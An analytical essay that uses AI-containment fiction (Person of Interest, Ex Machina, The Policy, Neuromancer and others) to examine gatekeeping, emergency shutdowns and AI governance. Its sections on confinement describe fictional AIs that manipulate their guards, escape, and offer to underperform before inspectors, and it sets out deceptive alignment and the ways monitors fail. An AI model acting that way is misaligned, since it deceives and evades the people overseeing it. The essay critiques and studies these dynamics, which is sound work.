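# Fiction about AI containment, emergencies and moral cost, and what it shows about AI governance

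## What these stories ask and what a story can show

In stories about AI containment, people have built a machine they think is dangerous and have to keep it within limits. Writers have told these stories in novels, films, television series and web fiction, and researchers now write them too, as timelines of how the next few years might go. In many of them, someone sets limits on a machine, the limits fail, someone takes drastic action, and someone gets hurt. All of this happens in "Zero Day", a single episode of the American television series *Person of Interest*, which CBS broadcast on 2 May 2013.

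The series is about the Machine, a surveillance system that the programmer Harold Finch and his partner Nathan Ingram built for the US government after the attacks of September 2001. It searches camera footage, phone calls and emails to predict violence, and sorts its predictions into "relevant" ones (threats to national security) and "irrelevant" ones (ordinary murders). In "Zero Day" Finch admits that he programmed the Machine to delete its memory and identity every midnight and restart 1.618 seconds later. According to MetaFilter's *Person of Interest* (2024), a synopsis with viewers' comments, he did this because the Machine had attached itself to him like a child to a parent and had altered its own code to take care of him, and he thought the world needed a machine to protect it, not a person. Only the core code and the relevant numbers survive the night, according to Person of Interest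 Wiki's *The Machine*, a fan encyclopedia entry. The entry also covers a later episode in which Ingram calls the erasure cruel, because memories make people who they are, and Finch replies that letting the Machine outgrow its code is an "existential risk humanity cannot afford".

The erasure fails because the Machine has been preserving its memories outside itself, through office workers who copy them by hand without knowing whom they work for. Decima, a private intelligence company, has released a virus that will force the Machine to restart. Finch had planned for a crash. After a restart, the Machine calls a payphone, and whoever answers gets complete control of it for 24 hours. Decima's gunmen, a hacker called Root who wants to set the Machine free, and Finch's own allies all converge on a phone in the New York Public Library. In flashback, Finch discovers that Ingram has been secretly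 trying to rescue people on the irrelevant list. Working alone, Ingram has saved five and lost seven, according to The A.V. Club's review of *Person Of Interest*. Finch tells him that people die every day and locks him out of the system. Ingram's own number then appears on the screen, but neither man sees it.

This plot raises three questions that recur across the genre. May people confine a system like the Machine, and by what means, if the means could wrong it or leave others in danger? Who may act when the confinement fails: the designer, the government that bought the system, or whoever gets to the phone? And who bears the consequences of the decision, when they could fall on strangers on a list, uninformed staff and possibly the Machine?

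### Terms

Containment means keeping an AI system inside limits on what it can reach or affect. Finch's midnight erasure is an unusual case, because it limits what the Machine can do only indirectly, by limiting what it can become. Quarantine means cutting off a system, network or place that people already believe is compromised, to stop harm from spreading. The two differ mostly in timing, since a developer contains a system before anything has gone wrong. Unplugging the Machine from government networks once the virus was inside it would have been a quarantine.

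Emergency intervention is drastic action taken under time pressure to stop a system, such as shutting it down, disconnecting it or destroying its hardware. Finch's phone call in effect sets a rule for who gets to intervene. Whoever happens to pick up becomes the gatekeeper, the person or body with authority to release, keep or destroy a confined system.

Moral cost is the harm or wrong that remains even when an action was the best one available. Suppose Finch was right that a Machine with a lasting memory would have endangered everybody, and that nobody could act on the irrelevant list without exposing the Machine. The seven people Ingram failed to save are still dead, and someone could still owe their families something. The term separates whether a choice was correct from whether it wronged anyone, two judgements that people tend to merge when they argue about "the greater good".

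Institutional ethics covers what an organisation owes to its staff, to outsiders and to whatever it confines, and who answers for its decisions. In "Zero Day", almost nobody answers for their decisions. Finch hides from the government, the government hides the Machine from the public, and Finch has not told even John Reese, his closest colleague, about the emergency phone call. When the Machine restarts, it displays four lines of binary code that spell out, in Latin, the question of who will guard the guards.

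### What AI safety work consists of

People who do this work for a living start with how developers make a model, and spend little time on payphones or lone inventors. In pretraining, the model learns from very large amounts of text, including fiction and plot summaries. Then, in post-training, developers shape how it behaves by showing it examples of good answers, having people or other models rate its outputs, and adjusting it towards the outputs that rate well. This gives the model a strong tendency to behave as intended but doesn't guarantee that it will, because the examples and ratings cover only some of the situations it will meet. Researchers use the term misalignment for cases where a system pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend.

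Developers and outside testers therefore test models in sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments set up so that nothing the model does there should affect anything real. They want to know what a model can do, such as whether it could break into a network, and how it behaves, such as whether it stays within its task. These tests matter most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line. The isolation depends on how well people configure the sandbox, and it failed in several incidents in 2026.

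Some companies also publish safety thresholds. For each one, the company describes an ability, such as giving serious help to someone building a biological weapon, and promises to have certain safeguards in place once a model has that ability. This means deciding what should count as an emergency before anyone is in a hurry. But the company usually writes the threshold, runs the test and rules on the result, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. The remaining piece is incident reporting, in which the developer works out what happened after a failure and tells the people affected, the public or a regulator. AI companies have very little practice at this, while airlines and their regulators have decades of it, and much still depends on what a company chooses to disclose.

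### What a story can establish

A story can show that a situation is possible, at least in the sense that its parts fit together. For example, a safeguard can work exactly as designed and still create a danger. Finch's emergency call is meant to rescue the Machine, but it also makes the Machine available to anyone who can find the right phone. One coherent example is enough to show this possibility, even without data.

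Readers can also use a story to work out what follows from its premises. Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest* (2013) does this with the phone call, calling it a stupid plan because it depends on nobody else learning of the arrangement and on Finch reaching the phone in time, and leaves no good outcome if Finch is dead. The review concludes that having no Machine would be better than having one in Decima's hands. That reasoning applies to any institution whose emergency powers go to whoever claims them first, and it would be just as sound without the episode. A commenter on the review questioned whether two of the premises were compatible, asking how the Machine could tell a terrorist plot from a private murder with only a day's worth of data. According to the fan encyclopedia, the Machine keeps relevant numbers overnight, which would help a little, but it would still have to recognise a plot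 as relevant first.

Stories can also show how people react to a choice. The blogger Mark Oshiro, in *Mark Watches ‘Person of Interest’: S02E21*, wrote that Finch had basically killed the Machine every day and made it start over. Viewers on MetaFilter sympathised with Root's outrage, and one who had never liked her as a character now thought she was right, because Finch had meant well by human beings but had been unspeakably cruel to a new form of life. The critic at Doux Reviews, however, found the Machine creepy and thought freeing laboratory monkeys made much more sense than freeing a computer. People who disagree this sharply about an invented case probably do value different things. These comments show that viewers can react in these ways, but they come from a few fans who chose to write, so we can't tell from them how many viewers do. How viewers react also depends on how well the story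 is told. One MetaFilter commenter marvelled that the programme's makers could get an audience to care about something without a body.

A story can't show how often something would happen in reality, because its writers choose the numbers. In Person of Interest, Finch and Ingram made 43 versions of the Machine. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, one learned to care, while the rest tried to escape, to kill Finch or to kill other versions. That is a failure rate of about 98 per cent, but the writers could just as easily have chosen a different one.

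A story also cannot be evidence for its own premises. The Machine has its memories copied out by hand, which bothered one commenter at Doux Reviews. The commenter calculated that re-entering a single terabyte in a day would take about two million fast typists working around the clock, or some 20,000 if the Machine first compressed the data a hundredfold. Other viewers defended the episode by proposing that the Machine saved only the essentials. They may be right, but nothing on screen can settle a question about storage and typing speeds.

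### Fiction as moral practice

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum defends fiction on different grounds. In *Love's Knowledge* (1990) she argues that reading a novel resembles life in that readers care about the characters, deliberate along with them and know that much remains hidden. Because the story belongs to someone else, however, the readers' own jealousies, grudges and interests do not get in the way, and they can practise seeing what is at stake in a choice. Her claim is about attention and judgement, so it does not require a story to be right about how computers work.

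Teachers of computer ethics have built courses on this idea. Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky, has used science fiction to teach the subject since 2013, according to AIhub's *Computing and technology ethics* (2023). She wrote a textbook with Emanuelle Burton, whose doctorate is in religion and literature, the computer scientist Nicholas Mattei and two other co-authors. It combines chapters on ethical theory with an anthology of twelve stories. They favor stories partly because of a weakness in the usual alternative, the case study. Burton, Goldsmith and colleagues argue in *Experience Report* (2026) that whoever writes a case study has already framed the problem, so the student skips one of the hardest parts of ethics, which is noticing that there is a problem. In a good story, the ethical problem comes up while the characters are busy with something else.

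Films about dangerous machines are also used in teaching. Burton, Koenig and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses*, offer a class exercise on *Terminator 2*, in which the military system Skynet runs perfectly until it becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war. Students consider whether deploying Skynet was rational, what frightened the operators, and who bears responsibility among the clients, engineers, managers, testers, regulators and politicians involved. They apply several ethical theories to such material in turn, concerned with duties, consequences and character, and use each to describe the situation before judging it. Burton and colleagues also warn that students drawn to "the greatest good for the greatest number" often count too few people. Asked about replacing factory workers with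 robots, they may add up the gains to owners and customers and forget the workers. Finch similarly invokes a greater good while leaving out the people on the irrelevant list.

The evidence that this teaching works, which Burton and colleagues collected from six institutions in 2026, is encouraging but weak. At the University of Illinois Chicago, roughly three quarters of students reported more empathy or compassion for other people after the course. Students at Carleton University in Canada rated theirs 4.73 out of 5 on average. Some in Chicago complained that the course was too much like an English class, and students with weak preparation found the reading hard. All of this comes from course evaluations and students' own reflections, which their teachers gathered, and three of those teachers wrote the textbook. The evidence shows that most students liked the method and felt changed by it,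 but it doesn't measure whether any of them later built a system differently.

According to the same report, students at Simmons University in Boston were sometimes annoyed when the fiction "contrived ethically gray areas". Their annoyance hints at the main objection, which is that the author of a story controls every fact in it and so controls much of what the reader will conclude. *Robot & Frank*, another film from the 2017 article, is an example. A retired thief with dementia has a robot carer, and at the end he wipes its memory to escape arrest. Finch does the same to the Machine every midnight. The Machine goes to great lengths to keep its memories, and viewers wrote of murder. But Frank's robot has told him that it is not alive and does not care whether anyone erases it, so an audience can take the scene as a sad farewell. Earlier in the film, the robot had hinted that it feared erasure,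 then admitted that it said so only to get Frank to exercise. The scriptwriter decides which statement is true, but a real system has no script in which anyone could look up the answer.

Defenders have a reply, which Burton and colleagues take from the philosopher Bernard Williams. He wrote that what philosophers offer in place of literature "will not be life, but bad literature". Whoever writes a thought experiment or a tidy case study also controls the facts, and usually gives readers less detail with which to question them. This seems right, but it only puts stories on a par with other invented examples and doesn't make them evidence. An author's control does little harm when readers are practising how to describe a hard choice. It does much more when they come away with beliefs about how machines behave or how often shutting them down is right.

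### Accuracy and influence

Whether a story is accurate is one question, and what it does to the people who read or watch it is another. A film can be wrong about computers from start to finish and still shape what a legislator fears; a careful and well-informed scenario can go unread. The audience for these stories now also includes AI models, because developers train them on text that contains so much fiction. Different kinds of evidence bear on the two questions:

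- By close reading, a critic can bring out the choices in a story and the premises behind them, but cannot learn whether the premises are true.
- Real events let investigators check those premises against what machines and institutions did, though a few incidents do not add up to a rate.
- Surveys show what audiences believe, and experiments that assign people to a story at random can show whether the story changed it.
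- In documented policy cases, historians can sometimes establish that an official watched a film and then acted, and much more rarely that the official would have acted differently without it.
- Training experiments, in which researchers change the stories a model learns from and then test the model, can show whether the stories alter its behaviour, at least for the models and tests they used.

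## Stories about confining a machine

A close reading of a confinement story can start by asking who holds the machine, under what rule, who can open the door, and where the arrangement fails. The answers differ considerably across five works. D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, is about a computer that the American government puts in charge of its nuclear missiles. William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) follows Case, a washed-up hacker whom an AI secretly recruits to help remove its own limits. In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014), Nathan, the founder of a search-engine company, brings a young programmer called Caleb to his remote house to test Ava, a robot he keeps locked up there. In "Matryoshka Faraday Box", a very short web story by the pseudonymous writer lsusr, an officer is alone in a room with a program she has orders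 to destroy. Alex Towell's novel *The Policy* (2024) is about a five-person university team in Berkeley, California, and SIGMA, the system it has built.

| Work | Institution | Rule of confinement | Gatekeeper | Point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* | A government and its defence scientists | The machine controls the missiles, and nobody can get inside to alter it | The president, until he switches it on; afterwards nobody | The makers have no way back in when it disobeys |
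| *Neuromancer* | A family company that owns AIs, and an international police force that watches them | No AI may make itself more intelligent | The police, and one member of the family | The AI works through people it has hired, and the family member gives way |
| *Ex Machina* | One man's private laboratory | Ava stays in her rooms | Nathan | The visitor he picked for the test takes Ava's side |
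| "Matryoshka Faraday Box" | An elite investigative force | The program talks to one officer for five minutes and then dies | The officer | The barrier holds, but the officer leaves with doubts |
| *The Policy* | A university team with military research money | SIGMA can only exchange text with the team | Eleanor Vasquez, the team's leader, who carries a kill switch in her pocket | The team comes to rely on SIGMA when it judges SIGMA |

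### One gatekeeper or several

The builders of Colossus worry that a spy or a panicking politician might interfere with the missiles, so they seal the computer inside a mountain and leave nobody a way in, themselves included. The walls protect the machine from people, which is the reverse of containment. Soon after the president switches it on, Colossus reports that the Soviet Union has a similar system, Guardian, and demands a line to it. In the film, the two governments agree, partly in the hope of learning what the other side's machine can do. The machines are soon exchanging mathematics that no scientist can follow. When the leaders cut the line, the machines launch missiles, and the leaders restore it. Every later attempt to tamper with Colossus fails, as its builders intended. They had wrongly assumed that any future wish to interfere, even their own, would be a bad one.

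In *Ex Machina*, Nathan makes the opposite choice and keeps every decision for himself. No colleague, board or inspector visits the house. When he drinks until he passes out, nobody is guarding Ava. A less obvious problem is that he designs, runs and interprets the test himself, so nobody can tell him it is a bad idea.

Adding gatekeepers helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a confined system has a 10 per cent chance of persuading any one guard, and two guards must agree before a door opens. If their weaknesses are unrelated, the chance of persuading both is 1 per cent. If they share training that leaves them open to the same argument, the chance stays close to 10 per cent. A further difficulty is that a system may tailor its arguments to each guard. In Towell's *The Policy*, SIGMA submits a single result with three justifications, each suited to a different team member.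 When the team asks to see its models of them, it lists a weakness for everybody, such as Marcus Thompson's intellectual pride and Wei Chen's dying mother. The team can't tell whether SIGMA keeps the list to exploit these weaknesses or to avoid exploiting them.

After a discovery that frightens the whole team, its members vote on what to do with SIGMA. Marcus and Wei want to continue, Sofia Morgan wants stronger isolation, and Jamal Hassan wants to wait for more data. Nobody votes to shut it down. Eleanor abstains and tells them that the final decision is hers. All five share the worry, but the decision rests with the person whose career depends most on the project.

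*Neuromancer* is the only one of the five works in which the AI's guard is independent of its owner. The Turing police can wipe an AI that starts to make itself smarter and arrest anyone who helps it. Three of their agents catch Case and charge him with conspiring to augment an artificial intelligence. They tell him that their treaties give them a lot of flexibility and that they create more when they need it. The AI, Wintermute, then kills them. The police resemble a regulator with strong powers and poor information, since they learn about the plot late and underestimate what Wintermute can already do through ordinary machinery and hired people. They also don't control the last permission Wintermute needs. Lady 3Jane, an heiress of the family that owns the AI, holds that permission and gives it up, and she is accountable to nobody.

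### Sympathy and routine

In "Matryoshka Faraday Box", Officer Scarlet Wei has five minutes with a program called Tiffany. If she presses a black button at the end, she passes a test and Tiffany dies. If she presses a red one, she gets counselling, three months' leave and the option to retire on full pay, but can never serve in the force. Tiffany tells her its makers gave it a single goal, which is not to die, so the test always ends in the worst outcome for it. It also says trainees once had to shoot an android that struggled and begged, until the force made the task easier on them by replacing the android with a chat window and the gun with a button. Scarlet hits the black button so hard that her hand bleeds. Afterwards she asks her commander whether it is worth it.

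Nothing escapes from the room except that question, and Tiffany was hoping for exactly this. It knew that Scarlet would kill it, and spoke for the sake of later copies of itself, in case enough troubled officers eventually changed the system. The force treats sympathy as a defect in a guard and has arranged the room to produce as little of it as possible. This makes sense if the pleas are only a program's attempt to manipulate her. But a guard trained to ignore every plea will also ignore a justified one, and the force has no other procedure for finding out whether this one is. (What people owe to a mind they confine is the subject of a later section.)

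Nathan, by contrast, needs a sympathetic guard. Caleb believes that he won his week at the house in a company lottery and that his job is to judge whether Ava is conscious. In fact, Nathan chose Caleb because he is lonely and kind, and designed Ava's face to suit Caleb's tastes. The real test is whether she can get Caleb to help her escape. Nathan learns that she can, but too late to stop her. He had treated Caleb as part of the apparatus and hadn't considered that an evaluator with a conscience might act before the experiment was over.

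In *The Policy*, sympathy for the AI, SIGMA, starts with an offer of help. Wei, whose mother has cancer, is alone in the lab at two in the morning. SIGMA has noticed the change in his searches and offers to look at her medical records. It warns him that he is vulnerable and that it could exploit this, and adds that a deceptive system would give the same warning. He nearly sends the records, then stops and logs off. SIGMA records that his trust in it rose despite the warnings. Candour can influence a guard as effectively as lying, and a guard who has learned to watch for lies may not notice it happening.

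Wei reports the conversation the next morning, and Eleanor makes two rules. Nobody works alone with SIGMA, and nobody puts personal information into a query. Both are sensible, but the first does not last. About ten days later, Eleanor is alone in the lab when a message from SIGMA appears. About forty days after she made the rule, Marcus is alone with SIGMA at 2:47 in the morning, questioning it about its own reward system. Towell writes that lack of sleep had worn away Marcus's usual caution. Nobody in these scenes decides to drop the rule or seems to notice that they have stopped following it.

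A stricter rule fails later, even though people are watching. After government officials become involved, a Dr Maher proposes a session to measure how persuasive SIGMA is, and Eleanor refuses. SIGMA then volunteers, asks for a single participant and hints that Marcus, whose work on consciousness it has studied, would be the most receptive, so it in effect helps to choose who will face it. Eleanor allows one hour and promises to pull Marcus out if his heart rate passes 120. SIGMA shows him hundreds of thousands of predicted versions of himself, discards almost all of them, and asks him whether that is killing. His heart rate reaches 127 with thirteen minutes left, but his colleagues behind the glass let the session run to the end. He comes out barely able to stand and never fully recovers.

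The scene draws on a real exercise. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI in text conversations and talked at least two volunteers into letting it out. His games show that a conversation can persuade some people to let the AI out, even when they started out intending to keep it confined. They can't show how many people would do so, because there were so few games and he has never published the transcripts, so nobody else can examine the arguments. The volunteers also knew they weren't releasing a dangerous machine, which may have made it easier to give in.

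Those games lasted a few hours, while a real gatekeeper would do the job for years. If a guard has a 1 per cent chance of giving way on any one night, independently of the other nights, the chance of giving way at least once in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97 per cent. The 1 per cent is invented, and a guard who has refused a hundred times may become harder to persuade. Still, the way small risks add up explains why Eleanor's rule mattered more than any team member's strength of character. The rule would have worked even on a guard's bad nights, if people had kept to it.

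### Secrecy and the pressure to open the door

Towell says in an online overview of his novel, both titled *The Policy*, that he wanted to know what happens when a research team "does everything right and it still isn't enough", but the team in the novel doesn't do everything right. On the eighteenth day, SIGMA works out that it is the subject of the research and not an assistant. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is due to inspect the project in two hours, so Eleanor moves the conversation to an encrypted folder and prepares a demonstration of protein folding. Marcus objects that this is lying by omission. She replies that if DARPA sees everything, it will classify the work, and the team will lose control of it and any chance to publish safety research.

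Her fear is reasonable, but she has hidden the most important finding about a dangerous system from the only outsiders who could check it. SIGMA then offers to support the team's plan by underperforming in front of visitors. Eleanor closes the terminal without answering. By then, the team and SIGMA are keeping the same secret from those outsiders. If SIGMA ever hides its abilities from the team, the team's members will already have shown it that they consider this acceptable for a good cause.

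Secrecy also isolates Caleb in *Ex Machina*. He signs a nondisclosure agreement before Nathan tells him what he will be testing, so he can't ask a friend whether his feelings for Ava are clouding his judgement. He has to rely on Nathan and Ava, who are both deceiving him.

The pressure to loosen the limits has different sources in different stories. In *Colossus* it is military. The government wants a deterrent that no enemy can frighten or bribe, and then wants to know about Guardian. In *Neuromancer* it is partly commercial. One of the founders of the family company had planned for AIs to make its business decisions, so the owners never fully shared the police's interest in keeping them limited. In *The Policy* it comes from competitors. Early in the project, Wei estimates that a rival programme in Beijing is three weeks behind and another in Abu Dhabi is two months behind. Whenever someone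 on the team considers stopping, someone else points out that the rivals won't. Marcus eventually says that the race is making the choice for them.

This argument has some force, because a team that stops does let somebody else take the lead. But it can be used to excuse nearly anything, and it depends on guesses about rivals whom the team isn't talking to. Sofia suggests publishing their findings, warning the other laboratories and agreeing on common precautions. Eleanor rejects the idea because she thinks publication would speed everyone up, and she might be right. But competition then becomes the reason both to continue and to reject the agreement that would make it safer to stop.

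### What a quiet year proves

The central puzzle of *The Policy* is whether SIGMA can be trusted, and it would remain even if Eleanor had kept all her rules. SIGMA stays where the team put it and passes its tests, but a trustworthy system would do that, and so would one waiting for a better opportunity. In a post about the novel, also called *The Policy* (2025), the central horror is that SIGMA "learns to look safe". This is usually called deceptive alignment, and the post breaks it into steps. A system acquires an objective its developers didn't intend. It understands that they are training and testing it, and predicts that they would modify it or shut it down if they knew about this objective. It therefore behaves well while they are watching and continues to pursue its own objective.

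Some invented numbers show how little good behaviour in confinement can prove. Imagine 200 laboratories, each with one confined system. Half of the systems are trustworthy and always stay inside. The other half are patient deceivers, and each has a 95 per cent chance of staying inside through a given year. After one year without trouble, all 100 trustworthy systems are still inside, and so are about 95 of the deceivers. A laboratory whose system has stayed put is one of these 195, so the chance that its system is trustworthy is 100/195. The same calculation in the form of Bayes' rule, which is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, is:

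P(trustworthy, given a quiet year) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.513

The laboratory's confidence that the machine is not a deceiver started at 50 per cent and is now about 51. With the same assumptions, it would be 1 / (1 + 0.95ⁿ) after *n* quiet years, and would take 43 years to pass 90 per cent. But a breach would immediately show that the machine is a deceiver, since in this example only deceivers leave.

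The answer depends heavily on how patient a deceiver is:

| Quiet years | Deceiver stays 50% of years | Deceiver stays 95% of years | Deceiver never moves while confined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 51% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 56% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 63% | 50% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 74% | 50% |

In the table, an impatient deceiver gives itself away within a few years, but no amount of waiting can distinguish a trustworthy system from a deceiver that never acts while confined. A deceiver that thinks it can't get out has every reason to stay quiet, so the better the confinement, the less we can learn about the system from a quiet year. Good barriers still protect people, but a system's good behavior behind them doesn't show that it is safe to remove them.

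### Other evidence

The characters in *The Policy* make a much stronger claim. Marcus lists behaviours, such as admitting uncertainty and accepting correction, and marks each as equally likely from an aligned SIGMA and a manipulative one. Sofia then writes on the whiteboard that the mutual information between SIGMA's true alignment and its observable behaviour is zero. Mutual information measures how much, on average, observing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a system is equally likely to be trustworthy or not, learning which it is provides one bit. In the example with the 200 laboratories, learning whether a system stayed inside for a year provides only about 0.025 bits, but that is more than zero. Sofia's figure is right only if a deceptive system would show every behaviour exactly as often as a trustworthy one in every situation anyone could set up, and Marcus's list covers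 only what the team has thought of so far.

The novel contains evidence against her. The team had earlier built a version of SIGMA with a weaker grasp of the people testing it. The main system gave consistent answers to strategic questions 89 per cent of the time, and the weakened version 61 per cent. The gap suggests that some of SIGMA's behaviour depends on what it knows about its examiners, though it doesn't prove deception, since weakening a system may simply damage it. The team could have followed this up with more versions and more kinds of question. Even Marcus treats SIGMA's behaviour as evidence, voting to continue because he thinks a manipulative system would have hidden its doubts better. His argument is weak, since SIGMA's exchange with Wei had already shown how well candour builds trust.

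A perfect record can be evidence against a system. In the post about the novel, Eleanor becomes suspicious because SIGMA behaves exactly as expected, "Too exactly". Whether her suspicion is justified depends on how often a trustworthy system makes honest mistakes. If it makes a mistake on 2 per cent of tests, it has only a 36 per cent chance of getting through 50 tests without one. If a deceiver that has studied its examiners never makes a mistake, a flawless run would lower the probability that the system is trustworthy from 50 per cent to about 27 per cent.

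Researchers can also look inside the system, and even a partial view can help. Sofia can match about 3 per cent of SIGMA's internal activity to ideas she has words for, and the team despairs over the other 97 per cent. But suppose a check of a model's internals raises an alarm for half of all deceivers and, wrongly, for 5 per cent of trustworthy systems. If the laboratory with one quiet year behind it runs this check and no alarm goes off, its estimate of the chance that the system is trustworthy rises from 51 per cent to about 67. Although the check misses half of all deceivers, one clear result is about as much evidence as twelve quiet years. If the alarm does go off, the estimate falls below 10 per cent.

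A second check helps as much as the first only if the two checks miss different deceivers. Training can also spoil a check. Sofia realises that if SIGMA hides signals in its written reasoning and the team rewards the resulting answers, the team is training it to hide signals. Developers who adjust a model until it stops setting off an alarm may end up with a model that is no more trustworthy than before. They need some tests that they don't use in training.

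SIGMA tells Eleanor that the problem can't be solved from inside the project, because the team judges SIGMA partly with ideas and information that came from SIGMA. A line of dialogue isn't evidence that this is true. (In *Story Feedback Request*, Towell says he co-wrote an earlier version of the story with GPT-4, a real AI model, but GPT-4 was no better placed to know.) Even within the story, the claim only rules out verification by the team alone, since SIGMA adds that the team would need an outside process that SIGMA had not influenced. Outside examiners could have brought their own tests and drawn their own conclusions, and some were on their way to the laboratory on the eighteenth day, when Eleanor decided to show them protein folding.

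## Stories about emergency intervention

When a confined system escapes, or seems to have escaped, someone has to decide whether to take drastic action before anyone is sure what has happened. Writers explored this problem long before they applied it to AI, mostly in stories about nuclear war. In Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler's novel *Fail-Safe* (1962), which Sidney Lumet filmed in 1964, the US Air Force responds to an unknown approaching aircraft by sending bombers to points where they must wait for an attack code before going further. The aircraft turns out to be an airliner that has strayed off course, but an electronic fault has sent the attack code to one group of six bombers. Their commander, Colonel Grady, can't check the order because the Soviets are jamming his radio. He concludes that war has begun and heads for Moscow.

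The waiting points are a sensible safeguard. In the film, alerts like this happen about six times a month and have done no harm, because a bomber without a code turns back. Once a crew has the code, however, it is trained to ignore any voice telling it to come home, because an enemy could fake a recall. When the president gets through to Grady, Grady thinks the call is a Soviet trick. The president has already sent fighters after the bombers, but the fighters ran out of fuel and crashed in the Arctic. One bomber reaches Moscow. To prevent full-scale Soviet retaliation, the president destroys New York without warning its residents.

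The Air Force refused to help with the film, which ends with a message giving the official position that American safeguards made such an accident impossible. Neither the message nor the plot is evidence about the real safeguards.

### The break-even probability

A small calculation helps in comparing these stories. Suppose officials think a dangerous system is about to cause a catastrophe. They can shut it down, but hospitals and power stations depend on it, so the shutdown will kill some people whether or not the danger was real. Let *p* be the chance that the catastrophe is coming, *w* the chance that the shutdown would prevent it, *L* the number of lives at stake and *C* the number of lives the shutdown costs. On average, the shutdown saves *p × w × L* lives. It saves more than it costs if

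p × w × L > C, or equivalently p > C / (w × L)

The right-hand side of the second version is the break-even probability, the chance of catastrophe above which the intervention prevents more harm than it causes on average. If the shutdown kills 2,000 people, has a 50 per cent chance of working and could save 1,000,000, the break-even probability is 2,000 / (0.5 × 1,000,000), or 0.4 per cent. Officials who think there is a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe should act, even though they will most likely kill 2,000 people without preventing anything.

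Now suppose that only one alarm in 1,000 is true. Acting on an alarm still kills 2,000 people, but it saves only 500 on average. Officials who acted on all 1,000 alarms would kill two million people to save half a million. Even a detector that seems excellent can produce alarms this unreliable. If a detector never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 100, and real attacks come on one day in 100,000, only about one alarm in 1,000 is true.

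The officials can do much better by checking first. Suppose a check confirms every true alarm and exposes 95 per cent of the false ones, but takes so long that the chance of the shutdown working falls from 50 to 40 per cent. Out of 1,000 alarms, the officials would now act on about 51. Those shutdowns would cause about 102,000 deaths and save 400,000 lives on average, so despite the delay, the policy would now save more lives than it takes.

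Other changes to the example move the threshold too:

| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| The shutdown is quick to reverse and costs only 20 lives | 0.004% |
| If no catastrophe was coming, the shutdown has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one | about 0.6% |
| A second plan, which costs no lives, would work 45% of the time | 4% |
| All 8 billion people are at stake | 0.00005% |

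The last row shows a problem with applying the formula to stories about the end of the world. When everybody's life is at stake, a chance of one in two million is enough to justify killing 2,000 people, and nobody can tell a chance of one in two million from one in two hundred million. The formula therefore justifies acting on almost any alarm, including a mistaken or dishonest one.

The president in *Fail-Safe* has a better case than that. For him, *p* is the chance that the Soviets would start a full-scale war if he did nothing more. If New York has 8 million inhabitants, a full war would kill 400 million, and destroying the city is certain to prevent it, he breaks even at 2 per cent. In the novel, the Soviet premier agrees that others on his side would never accept the loss of Moscow alone, so the real figure must be far higher. Burdick and Wheeler had to arrange a great many facts to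 get a president to that point. (Whether it can be right to kill innocent people in order to save others is a matter for the next section.)

### A safeguard that makes things worse

The formula assumes that an intervention either helps or does nothing. In Michael Crichton's novel *The Andromeda Strain* (1969), an intervention could do damage. A satellite brings a microbe back to Earth, and nearly everyone in Piedmont, a small town in Arizona, dies. The official plan is to destroy the town with a nuclear weapon before the infection spreads. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of plot devices, the president postpones the strike for 72 hours and has the town cordoned off instead. According to the character guide in EBSCO's *The Andromeda Strain*, an air force officer called Manchek later learns that a plane has crashed after flying over Piedmont, and he pushes for the destruction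 of both the town and the laboratory studying the microbe.

Manchek is wrong, because the microbe turns energy directly into living matter and a nuclear explosion would feed it. The president is right to wait, but he does so because of a nuclear test ban and how other countries might react, and he knows nothing about the biology. His cordon is a quarantine, which he can lift once he knows more, and he can still drop the bomb if he needs to.

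The scientists in Wildfire, the underground laboratory, don't have a choice like the president's. The laboratory has a nuclear bomb that arms itself if the microbe gets through the seals, and one man, the surgeon Mark Hall, carries a key that can stop the countdown. The official reason for choosing him is the "odd-man hypothesis", that an unmarried man makes the most dispassionate decisions in a crisis. The team's leader admits to him that the document describing the hypothesis was written mainly to justify handing a nuclear weapon to private citizens. Hall also learns that his job is to disarm the bomb and that he will never have to set it off.

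The designers guessed in advance that letting the microbe out would be the worse mistake, so the bomb explodes if Hall is dead, late or trapped. When the seals decay, he is in a section where somebody forgot to install a place to use his key. He has to climb past the building's automatic defences to find one, and he makes it with seconds to spare.

The scene is useful because the alarm detects a real breach but signals a danger that has passed. The microbe has broken through the seals, and the machinery works as intended. But the microbe has also mutated into a form that eats plastic and no longer kills people, which is why one of the scientists survives breathing it in. The sensors measure damage to the seals because the designers could build a sensor for that, but nobody could build one for danger to the human race. An automatic safeguard acts on whatever its makers found a way to measure,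 and here that measurement stops matching the danger at the worst time.

### When the audience already knows

Most emergency plots are simpler, because the audience knows from early on that the threat is real. In the film *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), a rogue AI called the Entity is taking over the world's nuclear arsenals and will have all of them in three days. President Erika Sloane refuses to order a pre-emptive nuclear strike and, over the CIA director's objections, lets the agent Ethan Hunt try to reach a wrecked submarine that holds part of the Entity's original program. Hunt and his team trap the Entity on a portable drive just before it can launch the missiles.

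Even with no false alarm, Sloane was right to refuse the strike, because she had another plan with some chance of success. The table above shows that an alternative that works nearly as well can raise the break-even probability tenfold. Hunt's plan, which includes a dive to a sliding wreck and a fight between two biplanes, succeeds only because the scriptwriters chose that outcome.

Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) describes a far larger emergency. In Vinge's galaxy, the laws of physics allow very intelligent machines and faster-than-light travel only in the outer regions. Human researchers there open an old archive and wake the Blight, a mind that takes over other minds and destroys civilisations. A ship escapes with Countermeasure, a device from the same archive. At the end, Pham Nuwen sets it off, and the inner region, where neither technology works, expands over a large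 part of the galaxy. The change can't be reversed. It traps the Blight, along with an enormous number of people who had no say in it and whose ships and machines stop working.

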